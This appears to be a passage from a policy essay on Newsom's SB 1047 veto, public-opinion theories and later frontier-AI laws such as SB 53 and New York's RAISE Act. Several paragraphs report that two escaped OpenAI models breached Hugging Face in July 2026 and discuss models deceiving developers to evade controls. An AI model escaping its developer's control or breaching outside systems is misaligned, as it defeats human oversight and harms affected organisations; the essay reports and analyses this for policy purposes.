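All these studies treat survey answers as what the public wants, so they can count a state as having defied its voters when few voters had a settled opinion. The SB 1047 polls make this weakness obvious. Survey organisations also ask mostly about prominent policies, so the studies include few technical bills like SB 1047.

### Business power when few people are watching

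In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Pepper Culpepper argues that business influence over policy depends on how much attention voters pay to an issue. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands set rules on corporate takeovers, which matter a great deal to company managers but hardly at all to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians had little to gain from learning the details and both politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise. Managers found it harder to control the outcome on executive pay, which angered the public.

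In Culpepper's account, unlike the argument about concentrated costs, the industry can lose its advantage without any change in who pays. If an accident or a scandal draws voters' attention, politicians start competing to satisfy them, and the lobbyists' expertise matters less.

SB 1047 only partly fits Culpepper's theory. Few voters were following the bill, and the companies used their technical knowledge to argue that it was unworkable. But the people who did follow it debated it publicly. Newspapers wrote editorials, Musk and Pelosi took opposite sides, and well-known researchers contradicted the companies on technical questions. The experts were divided, so Newsom could not simply defer to them. Both houses also passed the bill over the industry's objections, which the theory would not predict for an obscure regulation.

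Culpepper's theory fits what followed the veto better. He found that governments often gave technical questions to working groups in which managers had the advantage. Newsom also gave the question to a group of experts, but its leaders were academics and a think tank president, not managers.

### Politicians can misjudge opinion

A governor might also ignore the public because he misjudges what it wants. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate support among their own constituents on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates from voter surveys. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made larger errors.

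Broockman and Skovron suggested that politicians hear from an unrepresentative set of people, since Republican citizens had been more likely to contact them in those years. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that they also overestimated how conservative the public was. This makes it harder to attribute the error to something specific to American politics in the early 2010s.

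There is no record of what Newsom thought voters wanted on SB 1047. His office heard from many companies, investors and trade groups that opposed the bill, which could have led him to underestimate public support. But he had several favourable polls available and had spent months hearing arguments about the bill, so plain ignorance is unlikely. Even if he had known exactly how many people supported the bill, he could still have judged, probably correctly, that few of them would base their vote on it.

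### How much one veto should change a reader's mind

Suppose someone wants to use the veto to test whether public opinion constrains politicians even on issues like this. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Someone might at first think it equally likely that public opinion does or does not constrain a governor. If it does, he might still veto a popular bill like SB 1047 about 20 percent of the time, because of its cost, drafting errors or sincere objections. If it does not, the chance of a veto is higher, perhaps 40 percent, but a veto is far from certain because a governor who ignores the polls still signs most of the bills he receives.

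A veto is then twice as likely if public opinion does not constrain officials as if it does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by that ratio. For someone who began undecided, the odds that opinion does not constrain officials rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or from a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that it does.

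The probability rises to 86 percent if the two percentages are 10 and 60, but only to 57 percent if they are 18 and 24. If they are 20 and 40, it would take five such vetoes, with no signatures in between, for the probability to pass 95 percent.

Signing a popular bill is evidence that public opinion constrains a governor. With the same numbers, a governor signs a popular bill 80 percent of the time if opinion constrains him and 60 percent if it does not, so each signature multiplies the odds that it does not by 0.75. After one veto and two signatures, the probability that opinion does not constrain him would be 53 percent, almost where it started. Newsom signed some popular bills that technology companies opposed, including the 2024 limits on addictive social media feeds. Counting the SB 1047 veto but not those signatures would underestimate how much opinion matters.

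SB 1047 attracted attention partly because a governor had vetoed a popular bill. A writer who goes looking for a popular bill that failed will find one whichever view is right, and finding it is not evidence of how common such failures are. So the calculation above is valid only for someone who was already following SB 1047 before Newsom decided.

The veto is even less useful for deciding why public opinion did not constrain Newsom. Under the second view, he could have vetoed SB 1047 either because he yielded to the industry or because he disagreed with the bill on its merits.

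| View (illustrative numbers) | Probability before the veto | Chance of a veto on this view | Probability after the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion binds | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Opinion does not bind, and industry influence decides | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| Opinion does not bind, and the governor's own judgement decides | 25% | 40% | 33% |

The veto makes both versions, industry influence and honest disagreement, more likely, but it doesn't change their relative likelihood, because a veto was equally likely under each. They were equally likely before the veto and still are. Someone who began by thinking industry influence three times as likely as honest disagreement would still think so.

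Newsom's veto message does not show whether he objected to the bill's design or wanted to please technology companies. He would have given objections to the design in either case, since a governor would not admit to industry influence. Evidence can distinguish these explanations only if it is much more likely under one than the other. For example, an aide might say that Newsom had planned to sign the bill until a particular meeting. If that account were ten times as likely under industry influence as under a real objection to the design, it would change even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of industry influence.

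Even then the two versions could overlap. Lobbyists often try to persuade politicians that a bill is bad policy, and a governor they persuaded would sincerely disagree with it.

A third view, that public opinion constrains politicians only on issues voters are following, has the same problem. Few Californians were following SB 1047, so this view also predicts that Newsom was free to veto it. A better test would be a similar bill sent to a governor who still needed their votes, at a time when many voters cared about AI.

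## The laws that passed after the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and in September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. California could therefore still regulate frontier AI companies after the veto. It is less clear why these laws succeeded, because they required less than SB 1047 and some of the largest companies came to support them.

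### What the expert group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts and asked them for "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Senator Wiener's office. The group published its report in June 2025 and did not endorse any particular bill. The experts wrote that there was growing but still unclear evidence for several of the dangers SB 1047 had addressed, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

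Their main recommendation was to make companies disclose more, an approach they called "trust but verify". They compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written that September, quotes the experts' advice on several points:

- Developers should explain the risks of their models and what they are doing about them.
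- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protections should perhaps extend to conduct that is dangerous but breaks no law.
- Lawmakers should not rely on a single threshold, and should be able to replace the measure itself as the technology changes.

The group also stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety practices. SB 1047 had included some version of nearly all of this. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed that bill, co-led the group, but its report gave Wiener much of his argument for trying again.

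### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener went ahead with SB 53 before the report came out. In the spring, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) recorded no timely opposition in April, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

After the experts reported, Wiener amended the bill to require developers to publish safety plans, report on each new model and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill further. Its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), proposed annual independent audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut their models down.

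Amendments on 5 September removed much of this. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and raised the annual revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. Encode, one of the sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (Johnson, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Wiener said the same office had not engaged with him in 2024 while SB 1047 was in the legislature.

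The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to a provisional count in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). No senator had voted against the May version, but that version did not regulate companies' safety practices.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
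|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harms addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
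| Testing | Developers had to assess each model before release and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk | Developers choose how to assess risk and publish a summary of the results; no ban on release |
| Published safety plans | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, plus a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
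| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the Attorney General could seek damages | No general duty of care; penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own plan |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down models they controlled | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents |
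| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer breaks its plan, the state can seek a penalty. A developer could comply by promising little, although it would have to do so publicly. SB 1047 would have let a court judge a developer's precautions against a standard the developer had not written.

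SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. For a model that cost $500 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties.

SB 53 added some duties that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally and may never release to the public. The law also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

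Two escaped OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The law counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, and nothing suggests that anyone was. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 draft also counted a loss of control that caused financial damage, a much easier test to meet.

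SB 53 also kept the kind of threshold that Newsom had objected to. The trade groups pointed this out, quoting the governor's own experts, who had warned that rules based on a developer's size could miss small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The legislature partly conceded the point in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), by acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law.

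### Which companies accepted which bill

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said benefits likely outweighed costs; did not ask for a signature | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, according to CalMatters; not on the committee's list of opponents |
| Google | Opposed | On neither list |
| Meta | Opposed | On neither list |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

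Anthropic was the only frontier AI company on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It also argued that a common legal standard would stop competition from pushing companies to disclose less. KQED called the endorsement a big win for Wiener.

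OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, took a different approach in an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just signed the code and was committed to a federal agreement, so the proposal would have left it with few new obligations. Lehane also wrote that the European code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering.

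SB 53 includes part of what he wanted. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as the state's, but has no such provision for the European code.

The trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 were also unhappy with SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The groups do not seem to have fought it with anything like the public campaign against SB 1047 in 2024, though they may have lobbied against it privately.

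### What Californians told pollsters in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed survey, *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), came out ten days after Newsom signed SB 53. YouGov questioned 1,601 adults between 27 June and 24 July, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Seventy-seven percent wanted the government to make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Seventy-nine percent supported a state policy to protect technology workers who speak out about illegal uses of AI. Support for that policy was 86 percent among Democrats and 84 percent among Republicans.

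These statements came with no counter-argument, so the results probably overstate support in the same way as David Binder Research's May 2024 question, which also produced 77 percent. The sponsors also had some involvement in the policy debate. The president of Carnegie California's parent organisation had co-led the governor's expert group, and Omidyar Network, which funded the survey, was on the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters. The researchers state that they alone decided the questions and methods.

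The survey also asked which risks worried people most, and the answers were less helpful to Wiener. Seventy-two percent chose loss of privacy, 65 percent spam or fraud, and 56 percent loss of human control over AI. Only 38 percent chose the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers SB 53 addresses. Forty-five percent supported CalCompute.

Other polls asked about efforts to stop states from regulating AI:

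| Poll | Sponsor and position | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, May 2025 | Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; against a federal ban on state AI laws | 1,022 voters nationwide | 59% opposed a ten-year ban |
| Public Policy Polling, May 2026 | The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies; against weakening state laws | 866 likely voters in one California congressional district | 56% opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk |

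The wording mattered here too. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025), 50 percent of Republicans opposed the ban when the question described it, but 78 percent agreed with a statement that is hard to disagree with, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was writing a federal AI bill, represented the California district. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 43 percent of his constituents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening the laws. "Weakening" is a loaded word, and the release does not report how many people thought the issue would make no difference to their vote. The result still matters because the district had elected a Republican,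 and Republicans had been the party group least favourable to SB 1047 in the polls on the bill.

None of these published results shows whether people recognised SB 53 by name, or whether AI had become an issue that voters raise without prompting. An NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections comes nearest. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That suggests AI mattered far more to voters than in October 2024, when at most 8 percent of California's likely voters could have named it as the state's top issue. But the two questions are very different, because the exit poll named the subject for voters and combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of electricity bills or local land use without having any opinion about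 catastrophic risk.

### New York, Illinois and California's second round

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date.

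Illinois's law, SB 315, requires the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier.

OpenAI had by then changed its approach to California. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company called its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states would adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard. On 9 September it endorsed four California bills, Nair (2026) reported on the news site Forkast. SB 813 provided for independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405 provided for standards for AI auditors. The other two dealt with children's safety and with biological threats. Anthropic also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, and Newsom signed both that month.

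Nair linked OpenAI's endorsement to the Hugging Face breach two months earlier. That is plausible because the breach had made it harder for OpenAI to argue that voluntary testing was enough. But the company also had a commercial reason to prefer similar rules in every state, and it had stated that reason in 2025, before any such incident.

The five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including Wiener, thought more was needed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, they called on AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development, with independent verification. AI company employees had made a similar appeal a few weeks earlier in "Pacing the Frontier". The sponsors wrote that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could, and that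 voluntary coordination should not replace legislation.

### Attempts to override the states

While states were legislating, the technology industry and the Trump administration tried to limit what the states could do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement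 that federal rules already displaced some state AI laws.

States still faced pressure to weaken or drop AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. But that spring, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto.

In Congress the main proposal came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the same subjects that SB 53 and the Illinois law regulate.

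After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed rewriting the clause so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unpublished at the end of the month. On 22 November the National Governors Association urged Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, a position that governors of both parties supported, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

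At a public debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of CCIA said the industry wanted a consistent national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that even a three-year ban was too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By early December, Congress had passed no law overriding the states.

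### Did voters or companies make the difference?

One reading is that public opinion did not prevent the veto in 2024 but kept attention on the issue until legislators acted. Newsom had promised on the day of the veto that California would not abandon the subject, and he would have found it awkward to reject a second bill that drew on his own experts' advice. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against what much of the industry wanted also fits this reading.

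This reading does not explain the timing or content of SB 53 well. Support for safety testing was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, so a change in opinion cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53 differed from SB 1047, often in ways that moved it away from what voters liked. It left out the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm that AIPI's respondents had strongly supported in July 2024, but it kept CalCompute, which they had liked much less.

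The other reading is that laws passed only once the largest companies could accept them. SB 53 mostly required what those companies had already promised to do or already had to do in Europe. New York's law lost most of its penalties before Hochul signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the 2026 California bills. What the companies would accept explains the content of the laws better than public opinion does.

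The theory that these laws pass when the industry accepts them does not easily explain SB 53, which OpenAI and the main trade groups still opposed when it passed, at least in the form it took. They did not fight it as hard as SB 1047, but if anything short of an all-out campaign counts as acceptance, almost any law that passes will seem to confirm the theory. Connecticut's law is a clearer exception, because it took effect as law despite an industry group's request for a veto.

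Company acceptance also does not explain why the companies' positions changed. OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier models in 2024, asked for a way around it in 2025 and wanted stronger state rules in 2026. It may have expected worse laws if it resisted, in which case public opinion would have played an indirect role. The European code and the Hugging Face breach are other possible causes, and the available evidence is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

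Looking only at laws that passed can also mislead. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Testing whether company support was necessary would require comparing the companies' positions on the bills that passed and the 1,003 that failed. If company support was common among the failed bills too, it would explain little about why SB 53 succeeded.

The FRONTIER Act may offer a better test in 2027. CCIA wants a single national standard, while majorities in the polls oppose weakening state AI laws or stopping states from regulating AI. Congress will have to choose between these two positions if it votes on whether stronger state laws should survive.
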